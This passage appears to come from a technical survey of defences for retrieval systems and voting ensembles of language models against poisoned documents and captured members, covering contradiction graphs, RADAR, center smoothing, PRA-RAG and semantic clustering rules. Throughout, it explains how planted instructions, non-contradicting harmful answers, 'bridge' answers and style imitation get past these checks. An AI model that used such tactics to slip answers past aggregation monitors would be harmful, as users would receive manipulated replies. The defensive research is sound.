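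### Answers that contradict nothing

The method removes contradictions, but a harmful answer may not contradict any other answer. Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn. The honest members recommend cool running water, and a captured member replies that a certain brand of cream soothes burns. A good entailment model will label the captured member's answer neutral towards all the others, so it has no lines in the contradiction graph. Adding it to any set without contradictions makes the set larger and keeps it free of contradictions, so every largest set includes it.

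The entailment model is correct in this case, but each of its verdicts still counts as a miss under the theorem. Limiting the number of misses therefore also means assuming that the attacker writes something that contradicts most of the honest answers.

Shen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the attacker wants a specific result, such as the mention of a product that would not otherwise appear. The malicious answer therefore has to diverge from the honest ones, and the entailment model can detect the divergence as a contradiction. This works when a question has only one correct answer. There is only one best-selling phone, so "fakePhone" contradicts "iPhone 14". But the attacker in their example can often get the product mentioned without contradicting the honest answers. If the user asks for some good phones, a list that includes "fakePhone" differs from the other lists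 but doesn't contradict them.

Whether a neutral answer does harm depends on how the system uses the chosen set. In ReliabilityRAG, the language model reads all the chosen documents and may ignore one that doesn't fit with the rest. If an ensemble instead returned a single answer from the set, the advertisement for the cream could be the whole reply. A defender could prevent this by requiring answers to entail each other, but would then lose honest answers that are vaguer or more detailed than the rest, like "iPhone" in the earlier example.

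Shen and colleagues mention another way around the test. A document could make the model give a harmless answer when read alone and a malicious one when read with others. The theorem assumes that a document's content stays the same in both cases. In an ensemble, a captured member might similarly give the right answer and add instructions aimed at the model that writes the final reply.

Comparing answers in pairs also misses some contradictions. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) defines a conditional contradiction as one where two documents conflict only given a third. For example, "Anna is in Paris", "Anna is with Ben" and "Ben is in Rome" are compatible in pairs but cannot all be true. A contradiction graph would not connect any of them, so the system would keep all three.

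### Results under attack

The main experiments used ten documents, one of which the attacker replaced with either a false passage or an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The table shows results for the instruction attack with GPT-4o-mini. The Natural Questions figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100.

| | No attack | Top document attacked | Last document attacked |
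|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions, keyword counting | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions, contradiction graph | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, keyword counting | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, contradiction graph | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The contradiction graph kept nearly all of the undefended system's quality and lost little under attack. Its advantage over keyword counting was greatest on biographies, which is the best evidence in favor of comparing whole answers.

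These experiments don't closely match the theorem's assumptions, though. On average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word. So only two or three of ten documents may support the right answer, and one malicious document can make up more than a fifth of the relevant ones. When Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant documents with rewordings of relevant ones and attacked the last four of ten, the contradiction graph still answered about 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% for keyword counting.

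They also measured how often a malicious document ended up in the chosen set, which the theorem is meant to make rare. In tests of the sampling version with 50 RealtimeQA documents and Mistral-7B, this happened for 61.4% of questions when the malicious document ranked first, but for only 0.8% when it ranked last. Even when it ranked first, the system answered 55.2% of questions correctly, because the final model often ignored the malicious document.

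Shen and colleagues did not tailor these attacks to a particular model. More persuasive text can be harder to stop. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tested several retrieval systems, some designed to resolve contradictions, and one style of poisoned document succeeded 27% of the time against the most robust system.

### A graded alternative

A contradiction graph turns each estimate into a yes or a no, whereas *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the estimates as numbers and weighs agreement against conflict. It also starts with a separate answer from each document, but runs the entailment model in both directions for every pair. It then takes the square root of the product of the two entailment scores, and does the same for the contradiction scores. Entailment scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, so the result is high only if each answer clearly entails the other, though an answer vaguer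 than the rest still gets partial credit.

RADAR then calculates a centrality score for each answer, which is high if the answer agrees with others that have high scores themselves. Each document *i* has a value *S_i* for keeping it, based on its centrality and rank, and a value *F_i* for dropping it, based on how strongly it contradicts central answers. If *M_ij* is the combined entailment score for documents *i* and *j*, the system chooses which documents to keep by minimising

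the sum of *F_i* over kept documents + the sum of *S_i* over dropped documents + the sum of *M_ij* over pairs with one document kept and one dropped.

The last term penalizes separating answers that agree. Minimizing the total is a minimum-cut problem, which means dividing a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight. Standard algorithms solve it exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of documents, so RADAR could handle an ensemble of several hundred members without sampling.

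"Exact" here means the algorithm finds the lowest possible total. Chen and colleagues do not prove how many malicious answers the method can withstand. The scores also depend on all the answers, so a captured member can change how much weight each honest answer receives. In a contradiction graph, by contrast, the verdict on two honest answers depends only on those two.

The minimum cut doesn't exclude neutral answers either. Keeping an answer that neither entails nor contradicts the others adds almost no penalty, while dropping it adds a penalty equal to its value. RADAR later filters out answers whose embeddings have an average cosine similarity below 0.3 to the rest of the chosen set. This should remove an answer on an unrelated topic, but probably not the recommendation of a burn cream.

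Chen and colleagues compared both methods with keyword counting on RealtimeQA, using a DeepSeek model and the instruction attack. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| | Top document of 10 | Top two of 10 | Top three of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25 / 74 | 18 / 82 | 14 / 86 |
| Keyword counting | 64 / 7 | 48 / 28 | 59 / 25 |
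| Contradiction graph | 69 / 15 | 59 / 32 | 44 / 50 |
| RADAR | 69 / 11 | 64 / 30 | 61 / 30 |

Comparing meanings produced more correct answers than keyword counting in most of these cases, but it also let the attacker's answer through more often. A defender who mainly wants to keep out a particular harmful answer might reasonably prefer keyword counting.

The contradiction graph did worst with 50 documents, and sampling probably explains why. Under Shen and colleagues' standard weights, the top three documents have about 27% of the total weight, so nearly half of the sampled pairs contain at least one of them. RADAR avoids this by using all 50 documents. With ten documents, neither method samples, and the difference between them is small.

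Chen and colleagues also describe failures that occur when the honest evidence does not form the largest consistent group. For one question, the search returned only one informative document, and an attacker who replaced it controlled the answer. For another, the correct answer was Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov, the winners of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Many documents described the award unclearly, so the language model often extracted only Ressa's name. These incomplete answers matched each other and outweighed the complete ones, so RADAR returned the wrong answer.

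## Third view: find the centre of the answers in an embedding space

A voting system can also avoid forming groups. It turns every answer into an embedding, finds the smallest region that contains more than half of them, and returns the answer at the centre of that region. A poisoner who controls fewer than half of the answers can move the output only a limited distance. This limit protects users only if answers a short distance apart have nearly the same meaning, and the evidence for that is weak.

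### Why a centre is hard to move

Groups have sharp boundaries, so a small change to one answer can change whether it is judged to mean the same as another, and move many votes at once. In an embedding space, "Queen Elizabeth" is a point somewhere between "Elizabeth I" and "Elizabeth II", and adding it doesn't merge the two.

Choosing the centre also works better against harmful answers that contradict nothing. The burn cream recommendation belonged to every largest set in the contradiction graph, but it would become the centre only if more than half of the answers were packed more tightly around it than around any honest answer.

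*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proved the basic result for models that produce images or sets. The attacker makes small changes to a model's input. The defence runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs. An average would be easier to attack, because moving any single output moves the average. An output far outside the ball can move further away without affecting the centre.

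The same argument works for a vote. Suppose the system receives *N* answers and the poisoner can replace *k* of them. Let *c* be the original centre, and let *R* be a radius large enough that the ball around *c* still holds more than half of the answers after any *k* replacements. With 25 answers and three replacements, the ball must hold at least 16 answers at the start, because it may lose three and still needs 13.

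After the attack, the system finds a new centre *c*′, whose ball also holds more than half of the answers. Two sets that each contain more than half must overlap, so some answer *y* lies in both balls. The new ball has a radius of at most *R*, because the system picks the smallest ball that holds more than half, and the ball around *c* already does so. Going from *c* to *c*′ by way of *y* therefore gives

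distance(*c*, *c*′) ≤ distance(*c*, *y*) + distance(*y*, *c*′) ≤ *R* + *R* = 2*R*.

The defender can calculate this from the answers received, even if some are poisoned. The clean answers differ from the received answers in at most *k* places, so the clean output also lies within 2*R*.

The exact centre can take too long to find, and in an embedding space it may not correspond to any text. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two points in a ball of radius *r* are at most 2*r* apart, so a ball of radius 2*r* around one of them covers all the rest. The new ball may have twice the radius of the smallest one, and the bound grows from 2*R* to 3*R*. For text, this shortcut has the further advantage that the output is always an answer some member wrote.

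The proof needs the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but it doesn't need transitivity. Angles between embeddings obey this rule, but the common measure "one minus the cosine" does not. If B lies 30 degrees from both A and C, which are 60 degrees apart, the steps from A to B and from B to C measure 0.13 each, while the direct route from A to C measures 0.5. Kumar and Goldstein show that this measure obeys a looser form of the rule, which raises the bound from 2*R* to 4*R*.

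One of their tests used a face detector, which draws a box around each face in a photograph. For the median test image, they could guarantee that the box drawn under attack would overlap the original by at least 80%. This guarantee is easy to interpret because overlap is close to what the user of a face detector cares about. It is much harder to tell from the angle between two embeddings what difference a reader would notice.

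### From single texts to subsets

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has planted. The system retrieves eight texts by default and forms every possible subset of a fixed size. It embeds each text and joins the embeddings in each subset end to end into one long vector. It then measures the angles between these vectors and finds the subset for which the smallest ball centred on its vector covers more than half of all the subsets.

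The language model receives a weighted average of the chosen texts' embeddings instead of the texts themselves. Texts closer to the question get more weight.

The method requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poisoned texts. With *K* texts, *e* of them poisoned, and subsets of size *n*, the condition is

C(*K* − *e*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Eight texts form 28 pairs or 56 triples.

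| Poisoned texts among 8 | Clean pairs, of 28 | Clean triples, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 35 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

With pairs, the system tolerates at most two poisoned texts, which leave 15 of the 28 pairs clean, just over half. With triples, which Tan and colleagues use by default, it tolerates only one. With single texts, it would tolerate three, since five of the eight would still be clean. In a large collection, the share of poisoned texts it can tolerate is just under 50% with single texts, about 29% with pairs and about 21% with triples.

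The benefit of larger subsets is that each poisoned text makes up a smaller share of any vector that contains it. Tan and colleagues found that the guaranteed limit on movement shrank when they increased the subset size from three texts to five.

The main experiments poisoned 20% of the eight texts, rounded down to one. The table gives results for the model Mistral-7B under an attack that plants a passage written to produce a chosen wrong answer. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded. MS MARCO is another set of search queries.

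| | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26 / 46 | 33 / 18 | 17 / 48 |
| Keyword counting | 66 / 9 | 66 / 12 | 56 / 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 62 / 1 | 63 / 1 | 37 / 3 |

PRA-RAG blocked the attack more reliably than keyword counting but gave fewer correct answers, especially on HotpotQA, where a question often needs facts from several texts. With another model, Vicuna-7B, it did better on both measures for all three question sets. Across six models and four kinds of attack, the attack success rate never exceeded 9%.

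Some of this protection comes from averaging the embeddings, which probably dilutes any poisoned text that gets through. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the words of the chosen texts instead of the average, attacks succeeded 4% to 11% of the time. A voting ensemble has to show its user a readable reply, so it would have to either use a trusted model to turn the average back into words or return one member's undiluted answer.

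### What an angle says about meaning

Under attack, the guaranteed limits ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Luo and colleagues' threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.8, or about 37 degrees. Even the tightest guarantee therefore allows a shift too large to count as a match. The comparison is rough because one angle is between single answers and the other is between joined embeddings of three texts.

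The limits are so wide because they allow for the worst case in two ways. With triples and one poisoned text, the ball has to hold 50 of the 56 subsets, so its radius depends on some of the least typical ones. The shortcut for finding the centre then multiplies that radius by three.

The limits also can't be compared directly between models. On HotpotQA, the limits for Vicuna-7B were about twice those for Qwen3-8B, but attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against Vicuna and up to 9% against Qwen. An angle of one radian may separate unrelated texts in one model's embedding space and similar texts in another's.

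In the earlier vote of 12 for "Elizabeth I", 10 for "Elizabeth II" and 3 for "Queen Elizabeth", the answer can change completely within the limit. Suppose "Queen Elizabeth" lies 30 degrees from each of the others, which are 60 degrees apart. A ball must hold 13 of the 25 answers. A ball with a radius of 30 degrees holds 15 answers if centred on "Elizabeth I", 13 if centred on "Elizabeth II" and all 25 if centred on "Queen Elizabeth". No smaller ball around any of these answers holds 13, so all three tie, and the system may return the wrong queen. The result would then move by 60 degrees, which even the tighter bound of 2*R* permits.

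This happens because the method needs a majority, whereas an ordinary vote needs only a leading answer. If no meaning has more than half of the answers, the ball has to cover several, and the centre may be any of them or a vague compromise.

A bound on the angle could still rule out a specific harmful answer that the defender can name. If that answer is further from the current output than the bound, no poisoning within the budget can make the system return it. This would be a validity certificate like Ghitu and Wicker's. But with a bound of about 80 degrees, a typical figure for Mistral-7B, a harmful answer on the same topic would often fall within the bound.

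Tan and colleagues also bound only the input to the language model. Their guarantee covers the averaged embedding of the retrieved texts, and a small change in that embedding could still change the model's answer. An ensemble could instead apply the method to its members' answers, with one vector per answer. The bound would then cover the reply itself, and the method would tolerate captured members as long as they made up less than half of the ensemble. Tan and colleagues did not test this.

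The bound also doesn't guarantee that the chosen text is honest. To show that it is, Tan and colleagues also assume that every subset with a poisoned text lies clearly outside a ball containing most of the clean ones. A poisoner who can write a harmful text close to the honest ones would break this assumption, and the system might then return the poisoner's text word for word without violating the distance bound.

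### When counting verdicts is enough

The main evidence against this approach comes from Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. They built a protocol that uses a ball in embedding space to confirm that agents agree, then measured what the ball added. In their tests, ten language-model agents judged climate claims from supplied evidence. Each gave a verdict (supported, refuted or insufficient evidence) and a written rationale. Two of the ten were bad and, like captured members, could write anything.

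The protocol first picks the verdict with the most votes, which must have at least five votes. It then embeds the proposals behind that verdict and looks for a core of at least five proposals that lie within 0.65 radians (37 degrees) of one of them. If it finds a core, at least five agents sign a record of the verdict and the core's central embedding. If it finds no core, they sign a record of the verdict alone, if the verdict leads by at least one vote. Otherwise the protocol makes no decision.

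Xu and Ounis proved that the core cannot guarantee a verdict that a simple count would miss, which they call the containment lemma. If there are *n* agents, *f* of them bad, and a core has more than (*n* + *f*)/2 members, most honest agents must share its verdict. With ten agents, two of them bad, the core needs at least seven members. No other verdict can then have more than three votes, so the leading verdict is at least four votes ahead.

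But a lead of three is enough, because the two bad agents can have added at most two votes to the winner, so the winner also leads among the honest agents. Whenever the core is large enough to guarantee the verdict, the count alone guarantees it too. In a test on 50 claims, the two rules decided exactly the same claims. They decided 72% when the bad agents wrote without seeing the other proposals and 64% when the bad agents read those proposals first.

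The partition defence would need a lead of five here because its guarantee is stronger. It guarantees the same result as if nobody had poisoned the captured members, whereas the lemma compares the outcome only with the votes of the agents that remained honest.

The lemma applies only when every answer comes with a verdict from a fixed list. It doesn't show that grouping by meaning is useless for a question such as how to treat a burn, which has no such list. But if a defender can ask the members for a label, counting the labels gives the same guarantee about the label without an encoder.

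### A certified wrong verdict

Xu and Ounis also found a case in their tests where the protocol certified the wrong verdict. Five honest agents said the evidence was insufficient and three said it supported the claim. Both bad agents voted for "supports", which tied the vote five to five. The protocol broke ties in a fixed order with "supports" first, so that verdict won.

The three honest supporters and the two bad agents all lay within the acceptance radius. They formed a core of five, which was just large enough for the protocol to issue its stronger kind of record for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Two bad agents were enough to force a tie, though winning the vote outright would have taken three.

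The protocol required a one-vote lead when it recorded only a verdict, but not when it found a core. Requiring the lead in both cases prevented the error. This lowered the share of claims decided from 90% to 88% when the bad agents wrote first, and had no effect when they could read the other proposals.

This failure didn't require an encoder error. The proposals in the core really were similar, but their similarity didn't indicate how many agents disagreed. Other results in the same tests are consistent with this. The tightness of a core was slightly worse than chance at predicting whether its verdict matched the honest one, while the size of the lead was better than chance.

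### Honest answers spread further than the attacks

In a separate test, the bad agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the rationale. Some widened or narrowed the conclusion, for example by changing a time span. Others replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence didn't support. Counting verdicts can't detect either attack, so comparing embeddings should help most here.

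Xu and Ounis measured the angle between each honest proposal and the centre of the honest proposals for the same claim. Over ten claims, the median was 0.528 radians and the 90th percentile was 0.992, well outside the acceptance radius of 0.65. The typical angle for attacks was between 0.58 and 0.85 radians, depending on the kind of attack. A radius wide enough to keep 90% of the honest proposals would let in more than half of the attacks of every kind.

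Even at 0.65 radians, 60% of the attacks that changed the scope of the conclusion fell inside the ball, and 90% did when the attacker was instructed to imitate the honest agents' style. For attacks that replaced the reasoning, the figures were 30% without that instruction and 40% with it. More of these attacks entered the core than the ball, because the software also accepted proposals linked to the core through a chain of neighbours.

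As the radius shrank from 0.85 to 0.45 radians, the share of attacks admitted rose from 85% to 100%. With a smaller radius, this protocol found fewer cores and more often recorded the verdict alone, which let in every agent that had given that verdict.

The spread of honest answers also weakens the distance bound. If half of the answers lie about 0.53 radians from the centre, a ball that holds more than half has a radius of at least roughly 0.53. Three times that is 1.6 radians, or about 91 degrees, before allowing for captured members. Embeddings at that angle have a cosine of about zero, so the guarantee hardly limits what the system may return for prose like this.

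The angle does carry some information, since another language model tended to judge rationales further from the centre as more harmful, with a correlation of 0.43. Xu and Ounis also tested whether an auditor who had kept only the central embedding could tell a faithful summary of the agents' reasoning from a corrupted one. The auditor ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of the faithful summaries, the auditor caught only 21% of the corrupted ones.

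### Comparing words instead

A much simpler test did better than the encoder. For each proposal, Xu and Ounis listed the words found in more than half of the other proposals and measured how much of the proposal's vocabulary was on that list. They compared the two tests on 200 attacks and 400 honest proposals. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a test rates a random attack more suspicious than a random honest proposal. "Caught" is the share of attacks detected when the test wrongly flags 5% of honest proposals. The ranges cover attackers with and without instructions to imitate the honest style.

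| | Changed scope: ranking | Changed scope: caught | Replaced reasoning: ranking | Replaced reasoning: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 62–63% | 0–2% | 72–74% | 6–8% |
| Shared words | 87–90% | 38–40% | 96–98% | 68–80% |

Xu and Ounis attribute the difference to how encoders are trained. Encoders learn to ignore differences in wording and respond to topic and stance, which these attacks left unchanged. The word test detects the unusual words an attacker introduces. On a smaller sample, an entailment model did little better than the encoder, with a ranking score of about 65%. However, it compared each rationale with the cited evidence, not with the other rationales.

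Xu and Ounis conclude from how widely the honest rationales spread that no filter can work on free-form rationales from agents like these. That seems too strong, because their own word test caught a large share of the attacks on such rationales. The spread means that no threshold is useful with this encoder, but other measures may separate the same texts better.

However, the word test is probably easy to defeat. An attacker could copy the honest vocabulary and change only how the words relate, for example by swapping cause and effect. Xu and Ounis expect this to work but did not test it. They asked the attacker to imitate the honest style, but not to search for text that would pass the word test.

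### Shorter answers

Xu and Ounis then changed the form of the answers while keeping the encoder and the underlying language model the same. On eight claims, agents wrote a prose rationale of up to 120 words, filled in fixed fields or answered a factual question in at most six words. The table shows distances from the honest centre in radians.

| Answer format | Honest, median | Honest, 90th percentile | Attacks, median |
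|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Up to six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

With prose answers, the typical attack lay slightly closer to the centre than the outermost tenth of honest answers, but with short answers it lay well beyond them. Switching from prose to short answers cut the median honest answer's distance from the centre about twentyfold and hardly changed the attacks' distance. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 attacks per format, and they were cruder than those in the earlier tests.

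Only the median fell twentyfold. The 90th percentile fell by about a third, so some honest short answers still lay far from the rest. The distance bound therefore depends on how many answers the ball has to hold. If it only has to hold slightly more than half, its radius could be near 0.02 radians and the bound near 0.06 radians, or about 3 degrees. If the poisoner may capture 40% of the members, the ball has to hold 90% of the answers, and the bound rises to about 1.3 radians, or 75 degrees.

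A median distance of 0.020 radians means that most honest answers were nearly identical strings. Xu and Ounis point out that exact matching would then work without an encoder. For a voting ensemble, this suggests asking for short answers before choosing how to compare them. If most members then use the same wording, exact matching gives a guarantee about the answer itself, which is easier to interpret than an angle. An embedding could recover the votes of the few members who word the answer differently, but it would also have to separate "Elizabeth I" from "Elizabeth II", which differ by one character.

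## Can one poisoned answer change how the honest answers are grouped?

One poisoned answer can change how the honest answers are grouped if the test for sameness of meaning is not transitive. A poisoner who controls a single voting member may then split the votes for the correct answer or merge the votes for two wrong ones, even when the margin would be safe in a vote over fixed labels. Which attack works depends on the rule that turns pairwise test results into groups.

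### Why a transitive test would be safe

If the test is a true equivalence relation, a poisoned answer can join a group of honest answers, or start its own if it matches nothing, but it can't merge or split groups. If a poisoned answer P matches two honest answers, A and B, then A matches P and P matches B, so A must also match B. A and B were therefore already in the same group. P can't split a group because whether A and B match doesn't depend on P.

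When transitivity holds, capturing a member does the same damage as in a vote over digits. One group loses a vote and another may gain one, so a margin of 2*k* + 1 is still safe against *k* captured members. All the grouping rules described below produce the same groups, whatever the order of the answers. Every attack in this section therefore works only if transitivity fails.

### The greedy rule

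Kuhn and colleagues group the answers one at a time. The first answer starts a group. The system compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and the first member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. The published pseudocode doesn't specify which group to choose if an answer matches the first members of two. The examples below assume that it joins the older one.

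These comparisons leave out later members of a group. Kuhn and colleagues justify the shortcut by transitivity, since an answer that matches one member of a group should match them all. If 500 answers all mean the same thing, the rule runs the entailment model 998 times, while comparing all pairs would take almost 250,000 runs.

When transitivity fails, however, the first member of a group has far more influence than the others. In the earlier vote of 12 for "Elizabeth I", 10 for "Elizabeth II" and 3 for "Queen Elizabeth", the first answer decides the result. If it specifies one of the two queens, the vague answers join that queen's group and she wins. If it is "Queen Elizabeth", all 25 answers form one group. In a random order without poisoning, Elizabeth I wins 48% of the time, Elizabeth II wins 40%, and all the answers merge in the remaining 12%.

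### Splitting the honest votes

Suppose 10 of 16 members give the right answer and the other 6 agree on a wrong one. The margin is 4, so the vote should withstand one captured member, since that requires a margin of only 3. The poisoner captures one of the ten, and the system happens to compare that member's answer first.

Four of the nine remaining right answers match the poisoned answer and join its group. The other five don't match it, so the first of them starts a new group and the rest join that one. The six wrong answers match each other and stay in one group.

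| | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10 | 6 |
| One captured member, transitive test | at least 9 | at most 7 |
| One captured member, greedy rule | 5 and 5 | 6 |

The poisoned answer can be true. Suppose five honest members answer the Armada question with "Elizabeth I" and four with "Elizabeth I, the Tudor queen", while the captured member writes "Elizabeth I, the Tudor queen who never married". An entailment model might match answers that differ by one detail but not by two. It would then match the middle answer with both the shortest and the longest, but not those two with each other. Such a model is plausible, since *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports an average entailment probability of only 0.291 between the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. Ten of the sixteen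 members would name Elizabeth I, but the system would return "Mary I". A filter for false or harmful text would not flag the poisoned answer.

Repeated wordings make the poisoner's task easier. The nine honest answers in this example use only two wordings, so the poisoner needs a text that matches one and not the other. If all nine answers were worded differently, the text would have to divide them almost evenly.

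The possible damage grows with the size of the leading group. Suppose the leader has *a* votes and the system compares *k* captured members from that group first. In the worst case, each of them starts a separate group and draws in some of the honest answers, and the rest form one more group. The *a* votes then fall into *k* + 1 groups of nearly equal size. The runner-up, with *b* votes, wins if

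*b* > *a*/(*k* + 1), with the right-hand side rounded up.

One captured member could make a leader with 300 votes lose to a runner-up with 151, despite the margin of 149. This assumes the poisoner can find a text that matches exactly half of the honest answers, which may be impossible. But the example shows no margin that depends only on *k* is safe under the greedy rule.

### Changing the order

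The attack on the 16 members works only if the poisoned answer comes before the nine other right answers. If an honest right answer comes first, the other eight match it and form a group of nine. Shuffling the answers therefore reduces the poisoner's chance of success to one in ten. A fixed order is worse, because a poisoner who knows the order and the hash function can aim at the member that the system compares first.

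Sorting the answers by how common they are should help more. In the Armada example, "Elizabeth I" has five votes and would come first, so the poisoned answer could not start the group. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly handles answers in decreasing order of their average probability. It compares each answer with the most probable member of every group and adds it to the group it matches best, regardless of which group formed first. Sorting probably doesn't help with long replies, because each one occurs only once, which makes their order arbitrary.

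That method has another weakness if someone can poison its voters. The voters are adapters, small sets of additional weights for one language model, and they also judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The rule uses the "lower" equivalence probability, which in this kind of statistics usually means the lowest value from any member of the ensemble. If it means that here, one poisoned adapter that always outputs "no" could prevent any two differently worded answers from sharing a group.

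*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses a further variant to look for unusually uniform opinions in language models. The system gives the first unlabelled answer a new label, gives the same label to every later unlabelled answer that matches it, and then moves on to the next unlabelled answer. As described, labels never change once set, so this is equivalent to the greedy rule. But the inner loop of the paper's pseudocode doesn't check whether an answer already has a label, so a later group can take answers from an earlier one.

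Software that followed the pseudocode would give the poisoner more chances. In the vote of 10 to 6, suppose an honest right answer comes first and gives its label to the other eight honest ones. The poisoned answer doesn't match that first answer, so it gets a new label, which then replaces the old label on four later answers that it matches. The right answers again split five and five. The poisoned answer can now be anywhere from second to sixth among the ten right answers, as long as the four it matches come after it.

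### Merging two groups with a bridge

Other systems compare every pair of answers and group together all answers connected by a chain of matches. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that read both images and text, links two answers if they entail each other, then treats each connected component as a group. Gautam and colleagues do the same, and they also use connected components in their embedding version. With this rule, the groups don't depend on the order of the answers. The rule also forces transitivity, since two answers that don't match still share a group if a chain connects them.

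Suppose 18 members are asked which monarch's coronation first featured William Walton's march "Crown Imperial". Nine correctly answer "George VI", five answer "Elizabeth II" and four answer "Elizabeth I". The margin is again 4. The poisoner captures one of the nine and makes it answer "Queen Elizabeth", which the test matches with both queens.

| | George VI | Elizabeth II | Elizabeth I |
|---|---|---|---|
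| No poisoning | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| "Queen Elizabeth" joins both | 8 | 10 together | 10 together |

The correct answer now loses 8 to 10. Under the greedy rule, the poisoned answer would have to come before all the answers naming either queen. With connected components, it can merge the two groups from any position, and it only has to match one answer in each.

A single bridge can connect any number of groups. If the poisoner can combine all the rival answers, a leader with *a* of the *N* votes is safe only if it beats them together, which requires *a* − *k* > (*N* − *a*) + *k*. Even that margin doesn't help if the bridge also matches an answer in the leading group, because every answer then falls into one group and group size can no longer determine which answer to return.

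The wording of the test can make bridges more likely. VISTA's entailment judge is a language model instructed to ignore differences in detail and focus on the core claim. This should help honest answers of different lengths match, but it also favours vague answers such as "Queen Elizabeth". Gautam and colleagues include a filter for contradictions, which might block a bridge between two answers that clearly conflict.

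Adding an answer cannot split a connected component, because it doesn't remove any lines. But capturing a member also removes that member's honest answer, and if that answer was the only link between two parts of a group, the group splits. The poisoner could therefore target honest answers that hold a group together, as well as add poisoned answers that link separate groups.

### Complete and average linkage

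Grouping answers by connected components is a special case of linkage clustering, a much older family of methods. These methods start with every answer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups, until no two are within a fixed cutoff distance. Single linkage measures the distance between groups by their closest pair of members, so it produces connected components. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair, and average linkage uses the average over all pairs.

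With complete linkage, the poisoned answer "Queen Elizabeth" can join the five answers for Elizabeth II, but the resulting group can't merge with the four for Elizabeth I because the two sets of honest answers don't match each other. George VI wins by 8 votes to 6.

However, complete linkage allows the split, because one answer that doesn't match blocks a merger between two groups even if all their other answers match. Once the poisoned answer has joined the four right answers that match it, that group can't merge with the other five right answers, because the poisoned answer doesn't match them.

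The split still depends on which merger happens first. If the nine honest answers merge before the poisoned one joins any of them, they stay together. With a numerical distance, the closest groups merge first, so the poisoner needs a text that is closer to one honest wording than the honest wordings are to each other. A slightly altered copy of one wording might be enough, if the change puts it farther than the cutoff from the other wording.

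Average linkage resists the poisoned answer in both examples. Suppose a match counts as 1 and a non-match as 0, and two groups merge if the average over all pairs between them is at least one half. In the split example, 20 of the 25 pairs between the two groups of five match, so they merge. In the bridge example, only 4 of the 24 pairs between the enlarged group of six and the group of four match, so they stay separate.

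### Minimising disagreement

Correlation clustering looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest pairwise verdicts. A grouping contradicts a verdict when it separates two answers judged to match or puts together two judged not to match. If the verdicts are transitive, one grouping contradicts none of them. The number of groups doesn't have to be set beforehand.

In the split example, the poisoner wants to divide the nine honest right answers into groups of four and five, which would separate 20 matching pairs. Keeping the nine together and leaving the poisoned answer alone separates only four. The best grouping therefore has 9 votes for the right answer, 6 for the wrong one and 1 for the poisoned text.

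The bridge fails for a similar reason. Putting "Queen Elizabeth" with the five answers for Elizabeth II separates it from four answers that it matches, whereas combining both queens would put 20 non-matching pairs in one group. The queens therefore stay in separate groups, and George VI again wins by 8 to 6.

| Grouping rule | Split example, right to wrong | Bridge example, George VI to largest rival |
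|---|---|---|
| Greedy, poisoned answer first | 5 and 5 to 6 | 8 to 10 |
| Connected components | 10 to 6 | 8 to 10 |
| Complete linkage, worst order | 5 and 5 to 6 | 8 to 6 |
| Average linkage | 9 or 10 to 6 | 8 to 6 |
| Least disagreement | 9 to 6 | 8 to 6 |

Correlation clustering does well here because the honest verdicts greatly outnumber the poisoned ones. Suppose *k* captured members submit answers that match each other and one part of an honest group, of size *s*, but not the other part, of size *t*. Splitting the honest group creates *s* × *t* disagreements, one for each matching pair it separates. Keeping it whole creates at most *k* × *s* or *k* × *t* disagreements, whichever is smaller. Splitting therefore creates fewer disagreements only if *k* is larger than both *s* and *t*. With parts of four and five, this attack would need six captured members.

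This calculation assumes that the test makes no mistakes on honest pairs. Suppose instead that four of the nine honest right answers are short and five are long, and the test matches each long answer with only two of the short ones, spread as evenly as possible. Before poisoning, the tenth member's answer matches all nine. Keeping the ten together produces 10 disagreements, while separating the two styles produces 14, so the ten stay together and the right answer wins 10 votes to 6.

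The poisoner then makes the tenth member write a text that matches only the four short answers. Keeping the honest nine together now produces at least 14 disagreements, while separating the styles produces 10, so the right answers split into five and five and the six wrong answers win. One captured member can therefore defeat this rule too, if errors on honest answers have already brought the group close to splitting. A system could instead skip grouping and count how many answers match each one, which is called its pairwise support.

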